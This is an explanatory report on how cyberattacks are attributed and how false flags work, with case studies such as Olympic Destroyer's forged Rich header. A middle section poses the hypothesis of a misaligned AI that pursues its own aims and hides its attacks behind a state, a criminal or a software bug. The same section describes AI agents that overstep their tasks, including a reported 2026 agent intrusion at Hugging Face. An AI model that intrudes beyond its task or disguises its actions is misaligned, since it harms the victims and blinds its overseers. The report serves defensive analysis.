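# False flags in cyberattack attribution and the possibility of a misaligned AI posing as states or criminals

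## How cyberattacks are attributed and what a false flag is

In computer security, attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. Victims want it so that they can stop the harm, police need it to bring charges, and governments need it before they impose sanctions or strike back. Investigators seldom catch an intruder in the act, so they work mostly from indicators, which are traces that bear on who was responsible, such as a fragment of code or the address of a server. They compare these with what they know of earlier attackers. An intruder who understands this method can plant evidence that points to someone else, known as a false flag.

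The first step in attributing a cyberattack is to decide whether there was an attack, since a computer may also misbehave because its program has a flaw or a user typed the wrong thing. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Lin gives the example of an employee who finds a spreadsheet missing. Network records show that a supervisor's computer deleted it the evening before. The records are accurate, but they fit four explanations. The supervisor may have forgotten deleting the file, may be lying, or may have been tricked, or an intruder may have been using the supervisor's computer.

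### Machine, operator and sponsor

Lin distinguishes three possible answers to the question of who carried out a cyberattack: the machine it came from, the person who launched it (the operator), and the party ultimately responsible (the sponsor). Lin illustrates the difference with an invented case. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old named Karen. The attacker, George, had taken over Karen's computer from another one in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service, who had complained over dinner about some activity at the San Francisco site.

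Finding the machines is mostly technical work. Logs in San Francisco show the network address of Karen's computer, public registries show which internet provider holds that address, and a subpoena may get the provider to name the customer. Any of these steps can fail. The provider may keep its logs only briefly or have many customers sharing one address. If investigators reach Karen's computer, they may find malware there contacting an address in Greece, and they have to start the process again from that address.

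Someone could have stolen George's login, so George may not have been at the keyboard. Lin's investigators therefore look at other evidence. They know that the hackers who used this malware before were mainly Chinese. They also find that eight days before the attack, George asked about the site's security measures on a private forum that a US intelligence agency had infiltrated.

Identifying the sponsor is harder still. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing among them takes legal and political judgement as well as facts. A state might forbid hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it or do it itself, and governments have not agreed at what point in this range the state becomes responsible.

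Investigators do not have to settle these levels in order. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a group it called APT1. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient intruder, often backed by a state.) Mandiant traced much of the group's traffic to Shanghai internet providers and found that most of its remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It profiled several operators from their email addresses but was far from sure of their real names. It still had high confidence that the sponsor was a unit of the Chinese army, whose mission, resources and location fitted the evidence. The only alternative it could offer was that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work right next to the unit.

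### The kinds of evidence

Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, sort evidence by whether investigators find it on the systems that the attacker compromised or elsewhere. The most familiar evidence from compromised systems is malware, and *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) describes the many incidental clues it contains. Program files usually record when their developers compiled them, and with enough files an analyst can reconstruct the developers' working day and guess their time zone. A "debug path", the list of folders on the developer's computer, often contains a username and sometimes the internal name of a project. Passwords and functions that recur in two programs suggest a common developer.

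Investigators also examine infrastructure, especially the command-and-control servers that attackers use to steer malware after installing it. These servers are expensive to set up and maintain, so even rich groups tend to reuse them. Methods provide evidence too, including how the intruders got in, which tools they preferred and what they did next.

Analysts also use targets and motive as evidence. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, then researchers at the security firm Kaspersky, consider the choice of victim harder to disguise than most technical traces, because it depends on real-world conflicts and interests. They also warn that analysts read their own assumptions into it. One group they describe, Wild Neutron, broke into law firms, property companies, Bitcoin businesses, healthcare companies and a jihadist forum. No single government or gang had an obvious interest in all of those. Researchers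 concluded that the group was probably working for hire, so they could not identify a sponsor from its list of victims.

Evidence from beyond the victim's network can matter more than any of this. It includes informers, intercepted messages and monitoring equipment that intelligence services have already placed in an adversary's systems. Such equipment reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, notes that private security firms usually have no access to such classified material. According to the report, government investigators combine all these kinds of evidence, consider rival theories and state how confident they are in the result. "High" confidence means beyond reasonable doubt with no viable alternative, while "low" means that the evidence points to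 someone but has significant gaps.

A single clue is usually not enough to attribute an attack. Lin compares the process to using several weak radars that all show a target in the same place. Each could easily be wrong, but they are unlikely to all be wrong together. This reasoning holds only if the clues are independent, and clues planted by the same forger are not.

### Why matching works, and why it invites forgery

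Comparing traces with those of a known group works largely because attackers are careless or want to save effort. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade single out state hackers who do little to clean up because they expect no punishment. Programmers reuse code that worked last time, and attackers who normally connect through an anonymising service may forget to do so once. According to a 2019 article from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), file paths, timestamps and language settings are good indicators if the attackers overlooked them. But a username planted to mislead investigators can look exactly like one left by accident.

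Analysts who match tools to groups also assume that each tool has one owner. They attribute attacks that use the Snake malware to the group Turla, which is sound only as long as Snake isn't sold, leaked or stolen, as other tools have been. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, points to RawDisk, a disk-wiping program used in both the Sony attack and the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which most observers blame on Iran. That overlap could mislead analysts even if nobody was trying to frame anyone.

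When security firms publish the distinctive traces that identified a group, they unavoidably make deliberate forgery easier, because other attackers can copy those traces to imitate the group. *Wave your false flags!*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, observes that attackers study these reports to improve their own operations.

Some imitations have been crude. One component of Duqu 2.0, an advanced espionage program, contained the phrase "ugly.gorilla", the online handle of a Chinese army officer whom a US grand jury had indicted in 2014. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade dismiss the idea that the officer's group wrote Duqu 2.0, because other indicators pointed elsewhere and the group would have needed the source code of the original Duqu. They think the phrase could have fooled only a responder who searched for it online and looked no further.

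A stranger case is TigerMilk, a clumsy program used to attack Peruvian institutions in 2015. Its makers signed it with the same stolen digital certificate as Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Such a certificate normally helps malware pass as trusted software, but this one had expired in 2010 and could no longer do that. The researchers could think of no use for it except to cast blame on Stuxnet's makers. It is still not known how TigerMilk's makers obtained the certificate.

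### Four ways to avoid blame

The phrase "false flag" comes from naval warfare, in which ships flew another country's colours to deceive an enemy. Kaspersky's encyclopedia entry *False flag* applies it to attacks that pin the blame on a particular entity, organisation or state. An interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a foreign-policy think tank, uses it more widely to include a state that invents an activist group to claim its attack. This report uses the wider sense, in which a false flag points at a particular other actor or at a kind of actor. Concealment means removing or avoiding evidence without pointing at anyone. Together, false flags and concealment give an attacker four ways to escape blame.

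One use of a false flag is to frame a specific group. In November 2012 Turla, which most researchers regard as a Russian state group, realised that a victim's response team was about to find it. It installed rare Chinese malware that contacted servers in Beijing, then deleted its own tools and left. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade report that the response team spent many hours on the decoy. The makers of the malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics tried to frame North Korea.

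Attackers can also pose as unnamed criminals. The Carnegie Endowment interview suggests that a state's hackers can do this by using malware that criminals developed. Attackers can invent an activist group too, but that disguise is less likely to hold up. Sony's attackers called themselves the "Guardians of Peace", and the name persuaded few people for long, because no such group had existed before the attack or showed itself afterwards. "CyberCaliphate", supposedly a band of Islamic State supporters, was more convincing in 2015. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suspect that the Russian group Sofacy was behind it, citing overlaps in web addresses and registration details, though they hold back part of their evidence. Posing as an anonymous thief is arguably safer than posing as a movement, because only a movement needs a history that researchers can check.

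An attacker can also make the damage look like a bug or an accident. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software from 2005 that introduced small, systematic errors into engineering and physics calculations. An engineer who saw a wrong answer would have had good reason to suspect the model or the input. Repeating the calculation on a second machine would normally expose the error, but fast16 could spread through a facility, so the second machine was likely to give the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS inferred this from the code and has not identified what the saboteurs were trying to ruin.

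Attackers can also avoid attribution by leaving nothing that anyone notices. Rani and colleagues recount how the intruders who tampered with updates to SolarWinds network software used legitimate credentials and copied data for months without setting off an alarm, until the security firm FireEye discovered them in December 2020. The program that carried fast16 was in VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, for nearly a decade while almost every scanner passed it as harmless. We know about these cases only because they were eventually discovered. Attacks that stay hidden are missing from every list, and nobody can say how many there are.

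If an attacker frames a real group or invents a criminal, investigators have a suspect and may test the evidence against them. If the attacker disguises sabotage as a bug, investigators have no reason to look for a suspect. Both methods leave investigators with a mundane explanation, meaning a cause they already expect, such as state hackers, criminals, a software fault or human error. An attacker whose intrusion goes unnoticed doesn't need to provide an explanation.

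### Three situations called "an AI attack"

News reports use the phrase "AI attack" for at least three situations, and they raise different problems of attribution.

The most familiar case is people using AI as a tool. If a criminal has a language model write deceptive emails, the operator is still the criminal and the sponsor is still whoever the criminal works for, so little in Lin's scheme has to change.

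In other cases, an AI agent (an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps) goes beyond a task someone gave it. For example, a company might tell an agent to solve a problem, and the agent might break into another company's computers to do so. OpenAI's own agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such cases the operator is software, but an organisation started it and can examine its records, and the agent may not have tried to hide.

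In the third situation, a misaligned AI pursues its own aims and tries to avoid discovery. "Misaligned" means that its developers and operators did not intend those aims. Lin allowed in 2016 that an intruder might be a computer program, but had in mind a program that a person had launched for that purpose. With a misaligned AI, there may be no such person. The company that runs the model could bear responsibility for an attack that nobody there wanted or knew about, and investigators looking for someone with a motive might find nobody, or the wrong people.

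Evidence for one of these situations is weak evidence for another. For example, a gang's use of a chatbot doesn't reveal the chatbot's goals, and an agent that oversteps its task isn't necessarily trying to avoid notice. This report examines the hypothesis of a misaligned AI that acts for itself and hides. It asks how investigators can establish who acted when the intruder may have planted the evidence, and whether a capable misaligned AI would predictably hide behind a mundane explanation, so that its attacks looked like the work of a state or a criminal, or did not look like attacks.

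## Testing a striking clue: the Olympic Destroyer case

Investigators who suspect a planted clue can sometimes check it against something the forger failed to change. Kaspersky did this in early 2018 with the malware Olympic Destroyer, which carried a hidden marker identical to one in North Korean malware, and found that the marker had been copied. Identifying who had copied it required other evidence, and more than two years passed before governments officially named a culprit.

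### The attack on the opening ceremony

The Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on the evening of 9 February 2018. Around the time of the ceremony, the Wi-Fi failed for reporters on site, display monitors shut down and the Olympics website went offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. WNPR (2018) reported that the website went offline because the organisers had to shut down servers to prevent further damage. *Olympic Destroyer*, the first public analysis of the malware, by Mercer and Rascagneres, states that officials finished the recovery within about 12 hours.

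The malware was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes how it worked. On each machine it collected passwords from the browser and from Windows, built a new copy of itself containing those passwords, and sent the copy to other computers on the network. It ran the copies with PsExec, a legitimate Microsoft administration tool. It also launched a wiper, the component that did the damage. The wiper overwrote files in shared network folders for an hour, then deleted backups, cleared the event logs, disabled Windows services and restarted the computer, which could no longer boot.

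Kaspersky's analysts got access to a server at a ski resort hotel in Pyeongchang county, where the worm had disabled the ski gates and lifts. The attackers had released the worm from the server that controlled this equipment a couple of hours before the ceremony. Each copy carried the passwords and names of the machines it had already passed through, so Kaspersky could reconstruct the worm's route. It found at least three starting points: the resort hotels, the organisers' own server and Atos, an IT company headquartered in France.

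The attackers had administrators' passwords and could have done much more harm, but the wiper did not wipe local files and the worm did not erase its own components. Kaspersky took this as a sign that the attackers wanted researchers to find the malware.

### Three countries under suspicion

SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware* reports that security firms mostly agreed on what the malware did but not on who made it. Some blamed China, others North Korea or Russia, and most could cite a real resemblance.

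The Chinese lead came from Intezer, an Israeli firm that searches malware for reused code. It announced its findings on 12 February, and Talos, the security research team at the network company Cisco, later examined the two main ones. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool that the Chinese group APT3 had used. But that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download, so the shared code may have come from there. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that, as far as it knew, only another Chinese group, APT10, had used. Talos had no similar explanation for this function and said the malware's author might have accidentally left a real clue.

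The North Korean lead pointed to the Lazarus Group, a state hacking team, and its offshoot Bluenoroff, which attacks banks. Olympic Destroyer checked for a file called evtchk.txt, and the malware from a 2016 bank theft in Bangladesh had used the similar names evtchk.bat, evtdiag.exe and evtsys.exe. Its wiper also resembled Bluenoroff's, down to overwriting only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Talos considered the wiper better evidence than the file name, but noted that descriptions of both were public, so anyone could have imitated them.

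Five days after the attack, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future published *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), which reported more small overlaps with Lazarus programs but named no culprit. The company objected to how others were using code comparison. Software can measure shared code exactly, but analysts who accept a match of one or two functions can build a coherent case against North Korea, China or Russia from the same file. The company suggested that finding all these overlaps together might itself indicate a false flag.

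The case against Russia began when Mercer and Rascagneres noticed that the malware spread and covered its tracks much like NotPetya, which struck Ukraine in June 2017 and which Western governments blamed on Russia. But Kaspersky compared the code and found many differences, and the similar commands had already appeared on security blogs. Microsoft announced that Olympic Destroyer used EternalRomance, one of NotPetya's techniques for breaking into other computers, but retracted this a couple of days later. Talos did find some data structures from public demonstration code for a related technique, EternalBlue, which the malware loaded but never used. Talos thought the author had probably left them as a trap, though they could also be remnants of an abandoned feature.

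Other claims about Russia rested on less public evidence. The US firm CrowdStrike had seen Sofacy, the Russian group it calls Fancy Bear, stealing passwords in the sports world in late 2017. News reports connected the thefts to the attack, but CrowdStrike's vice president of intelligence said no evidence linked the two. In late February the Washington Post quoted anonymous US officials who blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the South China Morning Post's version of the story, *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018), the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic-related computers by early February and used North Korean internet addresses as a disguise. Experts cautioned that this access might not have caused the disruption.

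In *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, the security writer Schneier (2018) objected that nobody outside government could check the classified evidence. He also doubted the suggested motive, revenge for the exclusion of Russia's team over doping. He thought an attacker who blamed North Korea was more likely trying to disrupt relations between the two Koreas and the United States.

TechBeacon's *Who medals in the Olympics cyberattacks* (2018) quotes a Russian news agency's report that, two days before the ceremony, the foreign ministry accused Western media of planning to blame Russia for hacking the Games. This early denial is weak evidence of guilt, because Russia was an obvious suspect and had reason to expect the accusation whether or not it was responsible.

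### An exact match with Lazarus

On 13 February Kaspersky found a much stronger link to Lazarus, in a part of the wiper called the Rich header. When a Windows program is built, a compiler turns each source file into a piece of machine code called an object, and a linker joins the objects into one file. Microsoft's linker also writes the Rich header, a short list near the start of the file. Each entry records a tool, its version and the number of objects it contributed. A program with three C++ source files, for example, has a count of three in its C++ compiler entry. Microsoft has never documented the list, which is lightly scrambled and ends with the word "Rich", hence the name.

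The Rich header, an obscure block of data in the Olympic Destroyer wiper, was identical to the one in a Bluenoroff sample. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports a 100 percent match with known Lazarus components and no match with any other file, clean or malicious, known to the company. File names and wiping routines were familiar clues that an impostor might think to copy, but as far as Kaspersky knew, nobody had used this one for attribution before. If the match was a forgery, the forger had copied the header hoping that an analyst would eventually look there. Vitaly Kamluk, who led Kaspersky's research in the Asia-Pacific region, compared forging the header to leaving someone else's DNA at a crime scene.

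The match and the similar methods led Kaspersky's researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, but they hesitated because other evidence did not fit. Kim Jong-un's sister attended the opening ceremony, which made North Korea an unlikely saboteur. The attacker also handled passwords differently from Lazarus. Both encrypted parts of their malware and supplied the password when the program started, but Lazarus used passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the malware. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the worm stored it in its code, where any analyst could read it. Kaspersky acknowledged that a worm running on its own had to carry its password, but thought this made the password protection pointless.

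None of this disproved the match, since a group can change its habits and outsiders are poor judges of what Pyongyang wants. But it gave the researchers a reason to check whether the header accurately described the file containing it.

### Comparing the header with the program

Kaspersky first decoded the list. It was typical of a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft programming package from the 1990s, from three C++ source files and a few libraries from a somewhat newer Windows kit. This matched the Bluenoroff sample perfectly.

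It was a poor description of the wiper. A quick look turned up references to mscoree.dll, a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. To find out which version the author had used, the researchers built test programs with several versions and compared the results. The best evidence was the startup code, which Visual Studio adds to a program and which runs before anything the programmer wrote. Only Visual Studio 2010 produces the kind of startup code found in the wiper.

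The researchers then rebuilt the wiper's code with Visual Studio 2010 to see what its header should have looked like. The main entries compare as follows.

| Entry | Header found in the wiper | Header of the rebuilt program |
|---|---|---|
| C++ objects | 3, Visual C++ 6 | 14, Visual C++ 2010 |
| C objects | 11, Visual C++ 6 | 58, Visual C++ 2010 |
| Assembly-language objects | 5, MASM 6 | 8, Visual C++ 2010 |
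| Windows library items | 7, Visual C++ 2003 | 11, Visual C++ 2008 |
| Imported functions | 77 | 99 |

The wiper contained code from Visual Studio 2010, but its header had no entry for any 2010 tool. The header also included a count of objects from Visual C++ 6, but the program contained no code from that compiler. A standard linker could not have produced this combination. Kaspersky concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from a Bluenoroff sample.

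A second version of the wiper supported this. Someone in France, where Atos has its headquarters, uploaded it to VirusTotal on the afternoon of the attack under the name "olymp.exe". It lacked the 60-minute delay before shutdown, and its header appeared to be genuine. According to its timestamp, it was compiled at 10:42 GMT, well over an hour after the attack on the hotels began. Kaspersky suggested that the attackers wanted faster results as the ceremony approached, hurriedly built a new version and forgot to fake the header. Timestamps are easy to alter, and Kaspersky accepted this one only provisionally, but the proof of forgery doesn't depend on it because the first sample is internally inconsistent.

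### What the forgery did not reveal

Kaspersky's result is unusually easy to check. The company published identifying codes for both wipers and the Bluenoroff sample, so anyone who obtains the files can repeat the comparison. Nobody outside government could check the US officials' claims this way. But the comparison shows only that someone copied the header, not who did it.

Strictly speaking, the header does not even clear Lazarus. Igor Soumenkov, one of the researchers, said at a conference in March 2018 that Kaspersky had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group", according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). The header alone cannot support that confidence. Lazarus had its own malware to copy from, and could have planted a bad forgery of itself so that researchers would find the flaw and rule it out. Kaspersky considered this possibility in its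 written report but rejected it, because such a plan would depend on researchers being exactly skilled enough to find the flaw, and because Lazarus had no sensible motive and different habits. Those are good reasons, but they are judgements about behaviour, and people were already arguing over such judgements before anyone decoded the header.

Kaspersky looked for the real attackers by tracing their servers. The infected hotel machine had contacted a server in Argentina, which a Bulgarian reseller had supplied to a customer who used an encrypted email service and connected from Norway. The Norwegian address belonged to NordVPN, a service that hides its users' locations. A suspicious web domain led to MonoVM, a hosting company that accepts bitcoin. Sofacy had used both services before, but any customer with bitcoin could use them. Kaspersky noted the overlap but said it did not amount to an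 attribution. Lazarus had earlier planted false clues pointing to Russians, so Sofacy might have framed Lazarus in revenge, or a third party might be framing Sofacy in turn.

"Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible," Kamluk told reporters, according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*.

### The attribution to Russian military intelligence

On 15 October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. The indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (US Department of Justice, 2020), alleges that two of the officers, Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed components of Olympic Destroyer. It also alleges that the unit spent the preceding months analysing Lazarus malware, including its wipers, to mimic it. Its description of this disguise does not mention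 the Rich header.

Britain made the same accusation four days later. The UK Government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible and says that it posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. If that is right, at least some of the Chinese overlaps may have been deliberate too. The statement doesn't specify which, and it contains almost no technical evidence.

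The indictment is far more detailed and describes how the officers broke into an IT supplier's network by 21 December 2017, took passwords from more than 16,000 computers and servers, and opened files on the layout of the Olympic network. According to the prosecutors, the unit also used some of the attack's infrastructure to set up email accounts in the name of a chief executive at one of the Games' timekeeping partners. Shortly after releasing the malware, the unit logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of the damage.

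Prosecutors describe these acts without explaining how they learned of them. Winterford, in *Sandworm operators indicted*, calls the visibility into the GRU "stunning" and infers that someone had been inside its systems for a while. The companies that provided the attackers' accounts may also have contributed. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) acknowledges help from Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco and several foreign governments. It also states that the charges are accusations and that the officers are presumed innocent. Moscow has repeatedly denied the accusations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

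Outsiders therefore have to take much of the case on trust, but parts of it agree with evidence that private researchers found earlier. Prosecutors say that on 28 December 2017 one of the officers posed as South Korea's counterterrorism centre and sent an email with an infected document. In 2018 Kaspersky had described what appears to be the same mailing, and had linked it to the worm because the document contained commands very similar to ones on a victim's network. The indictment also says that the attackers ran the wiper on the IT supplier's network at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time (10:42 GMT). The second wiper was compiled in that same minute, if its timestamp is genuine.

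The group's later targets also fit the attribution to the GRU. In *Olympic Destroyer returns*, Kaspersky found the same attackers targeting European organisations that protect against chemical and biological threats. The US Department of Justice says that in April 2018 Unit 74455 sent deceptive emails to the international chemical weapons watchdog and a British defence laboratory. Both were investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in England.

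The prosecutors present the attacks as a response to the suspension of Russia's Olympic committee on 5 December 2017. But by their own dates, preparations for the email campaign began about a month before the suspension, and preparations for the malware attack began the day before it. The suspension therefore can't have prompted the operation, though Russia may have acted out of anger over the doping dispute, which had been running for years, or in anticipation of the suspension.

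A chart in Mandiant's *APT44* (2024) shows Sandworm as Unit 74455 and Sofacy, also known as APT28, as Unit 26165, both within the GRU. If the indictment is right, the clues that reminded Kaspersky of Sofacy pointed to the correct sponsor, the GRU, but to the wrong unit within it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Olympic Destroyer* (2019), an entry in a standard reference on attackers' methods, now attributes the malware to Sandworm.

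### Would a better forgery have worked?

The forgers could have avoided the contradiction by building the wiper with Visual Studio 6 and arranging the code so that the counts in the header were accurate. This would have taken extra work, but it was possible, since Lazarus had evidently built programs that way. They would also have had to resist rushing out a second version. Kaspersky would then have had an exact match, a weak password and a suspicion that the match was too good to be true. It might have declined to blame North Korea, but it could not have proved that the clue was false. Other firms, with less access to the victims, might well have blamed Lazarus.

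Forging the header more carefully would probably not have kept the US government from blaming the GRU. The officials who spoke to the Washington Post in February 2018 suspected Unit 74455 weeks before Kaspersky published its analysis. They seem to have relied on evidence that the contents of the wiper could not affect, such as the hackers' access to Olympic computers. Such a forgery could thus have fooled analysts who had only the malware without fooling an intelligence agency.

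Kaspersky speculated that the forgers might also have planted the false clues as practice, to see how researchers responded and forge better next time.

Winterford calls the disguise "a little sloppy" and says it held up for only a few days. This doesn't show that false flags generally fail, because successful ones go uncounted. Had this one worked, databases would now list the attack as the work of Lazarus, and analysts might be using its features to recognise other Lazarus attacks. In every known case, the forger made a mistake or an investigator had other evidence, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases.

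Forgeries are most likely to escape notice when they blame whoever investigators already suspect, because investigators then have less reason to check the evidence. Kaspersky re-examined the header because North Korea was an implausible culprit. If the same malware had struck a South Korean bank while relations with the North were bad, an exact match with Lazarus would have confirmed what everyone expected, and investigators might not have compared the header with the startup code.

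## Ranking clues by what they cost to fake

The makers of Olympic Destroyer could easily copy a header from an old malware sample, but hiding which computers they had broken into, and when, would have been much harder. Investigators who suspect deception can give more weight to clues that would have been harder to fake.

### Signals and indices

This way of reasoning comes from the study of diplomacy. A government that wants to seem ready for war will say it is ready whether or not that is true, so its rivals look for behaviour that a bluffer could not imitate. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the point in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), a survey of Jervis's work, the book distinguishes signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental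 make-up to fake". A promise to defend an ally is a signal. Keeping an army on the ally's border is closer to an index, because a government that did not mean to fight would probably not pay for it.

A Korean word in malware is a signal, since anyone can type one. Two years of break-ins at the ministries of North Korea's rivals would be closer to an index, because an impostor would have to carry them all out, against victims it might not care about, just to look North Korean.

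"Costly" and "integral" clues are hard to fake for different reasons. A rich attacker can pay for extra servers or spend months on preparation, but money does not help if the disguise conflicts with the purpose of the attack, as when a saboteur poses as a thief who will return the victim's files.

How hard a clue is to fake also depends on who is faking it. A Russian speaker can use Russian slang without effort, and a state agency may be able to steal another group's private code when a lone criminal could not. So the same clue can be good evidence against one suspect and poor evidence against another. Published cases suggest roughly the following order, from easiest to hardest to fake.

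| Clue | What a forger needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Language strings and timestamps | A few edits | Sounding like a native speaker; keeping many files consistent |
| Reused code | A public copy, or access to private code | Groups guard their private code closely |
| Build metadata | A sample to copy | The copy must agree with the rest of the program |
| Infrastructure | Similar servers, or control of the real ones | Hosting companies and network operators keep records |
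| Working habits over months | Sustained imitation | One lapse can expose the real operators |
| Targets and motive | Victims that the framed party would choose | The effort diverts the forger from its own aims |
| Intelligence from inside the actor's organisation | Deceiving informers and eavesdroppers | The forger seldom knows what they can see |

### How firm the order is

Cloud Atlas, an espionage campaign that the security firm Blue Coat exposed in December 2014, shows how little weight the easiest clues to fake deserve. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade found Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen" in its BlackBerry malware, Hindi characters in the Android version, and the name "JohnClerk" in a folder path in the iPhone version. The operators seemed to connect from South Korea, but most of those addresses belonged to home routers they had hijacked. The clues may have been deliberate,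 or the programmers may have borrowed code from several sources. Either way, researchers set them aside because other evidence pointed to an older and probably Russian-speaking group, Red October. The two campaigns used similar bait documents and a nearly identical compression method, and both mainly targeted Russian officials and diplomats.

Some language clues are harder to fake than others. Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) discusses Careto, a spying operation whose malware contained Spanish slang, including a contraction of a coarse oath in the name of an encryption key. Kaspersky's researchers thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use such words. Rid and Buchanan still consider language clues relatively easy for a sophisticated forger to plant.

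Shared code is stronger evidence of a common author when few others could have had it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet and Duqu, because the two programs shared important modules that were not widely available. But a rare tool can become common if it leaks. The Cipher Brief gives the example of EternalBlue, a break-in technique reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). WannaCry and NotPetya both used it, but investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

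Working habits are the most disputable entry in the table. The 2014 US indictment of five Chinese officers alleged that they turned off their malware's control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a timetable that matched office hours in Shanghai. Investigators often use such patterns as supporting evidence, but Rid and Buchanan call them "easy to fake". They are right about timing, since an attacker can keep another country's hours. Habits become hard to fake only when they include many choices over a long period, such as how much effort the group spends on each target, how carefully it cleans up and which mistakes it repeats.

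Skill also belongs on the list, because attackers can pretend to be less skilled than they are but not more. Stuxnet exploited four or five previously unknown flaws, and its makers had to test it on the same model of centrifuge that Iran used. Rid and Buchanan reason that no non-state group, and few governments, could have done this.

### A persona, a ransom note and a borrowed server

In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and seized its social media accounts. They had built up the name in the preceding months by hijacking the Albuquerque Journal's mobile app, US Central Command's Twitter and YouTube accounts, and Newsweek's Twitter account. The attack came three months after the murders at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, when France had reason to expect jihadist violence.

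The hackers had invented an identity and a cause, which are easy to fake, but they were less careful with infrastructure. The security firm FireEye found that the website publishing TV5Monde's data sat in the same block of internet addresses as known servers of Sofacy, the Russian group. A shared address block is weak evidence by itself, because a hosting company may rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers. Other researchers found better evidence when they linked the registration details of the CyberCaliphate's domain to Sofacy domains. Researchers were already suspicious because the persona had no history before December 2014. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade think the persona could have stayed useful longer if its operators had avoided a couple of small errors.

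The same two researchers suspected Sofacy of inventing another group, the Yemen Cyber Army, which attacked Saudi targets in 2015. The evidence was weaker in this case. The group used a Russian email service and a hosting provider that Sofacy liked, but so did many other people. Many researchers blamed Iran instead, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade admit they had no solid proof.

NotPetya's makers faked a criminal motive. The malware spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and showed victims a demand for $300 in bitcoin to unlock their files. Genuine ransomware gives each victim an identifying code, which the criminals use to work out the right key after payment. Kaspersky's researchers found that NotPetya's identifying codes were random characters from which no one could have recovered a key, so payment could not have brought the files back. The attackers had also told every victim to write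 to a single email address, which the provider shut down the same day.

Incompetent criminals could also have built NotPetya's broken payment system, so it didn't prove that a state was responsible. But the attackers distributed the malware through an update to Ukrainian tax software, a skilled operation that fits poorly with such carelessness about money. The 2020 indictment of Unit 74455's officers covers NotPetya as well as Olympic Destroyer. A better disguise would have required a working way to restore the data, which was technically possible but would have undone the damage for anyone who paid.

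Turla went to greater effort and took over another country's real servers. In June 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that Turla, the Russian group that had planted Chinese malware in 2012, had hijacked the infrastructure of an Iranian group known as OilRig. In October the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre jointly reported that Turla had broken into the Iranians' control servers and used them to send its own tools to some of the Iranians' victims. It had also stolen recordings of the Iranian operators' keystrokes. The agencies concluded that the Iranians were almost certainly unaware of this.

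In this case, a victim who traced the servers to Iranian hackers would have been right about who owned them but wrong to blame the owners for the intrusion. Symantec noticed the takeover because a heavily modified password-stealing program, which it had seen only Turla use, arrived through the Iranian servers. The agencies also found machines that were infected from an Iranian address and later controlled from Turla's own infrastructure. Turla may have cared more about access than disguise, since the takeover gave it ready-made victims and stolen data.

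Symantec's clue was a piece of code, which ranks below infrastructure in the table. How hard a clue is to fake matters only if the attacker thought of faking it. Turla took the trouble to capture a state's servers but then sent its own recognisable tool through them.

### Forging the whole picture

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution improves as investigators draw on more kinds of sources, which they call widening the aperture. Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with traces from the victims' computers, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment, and a forger working inside the victims' computers could not have altered those photographs.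 Together, these sources let investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

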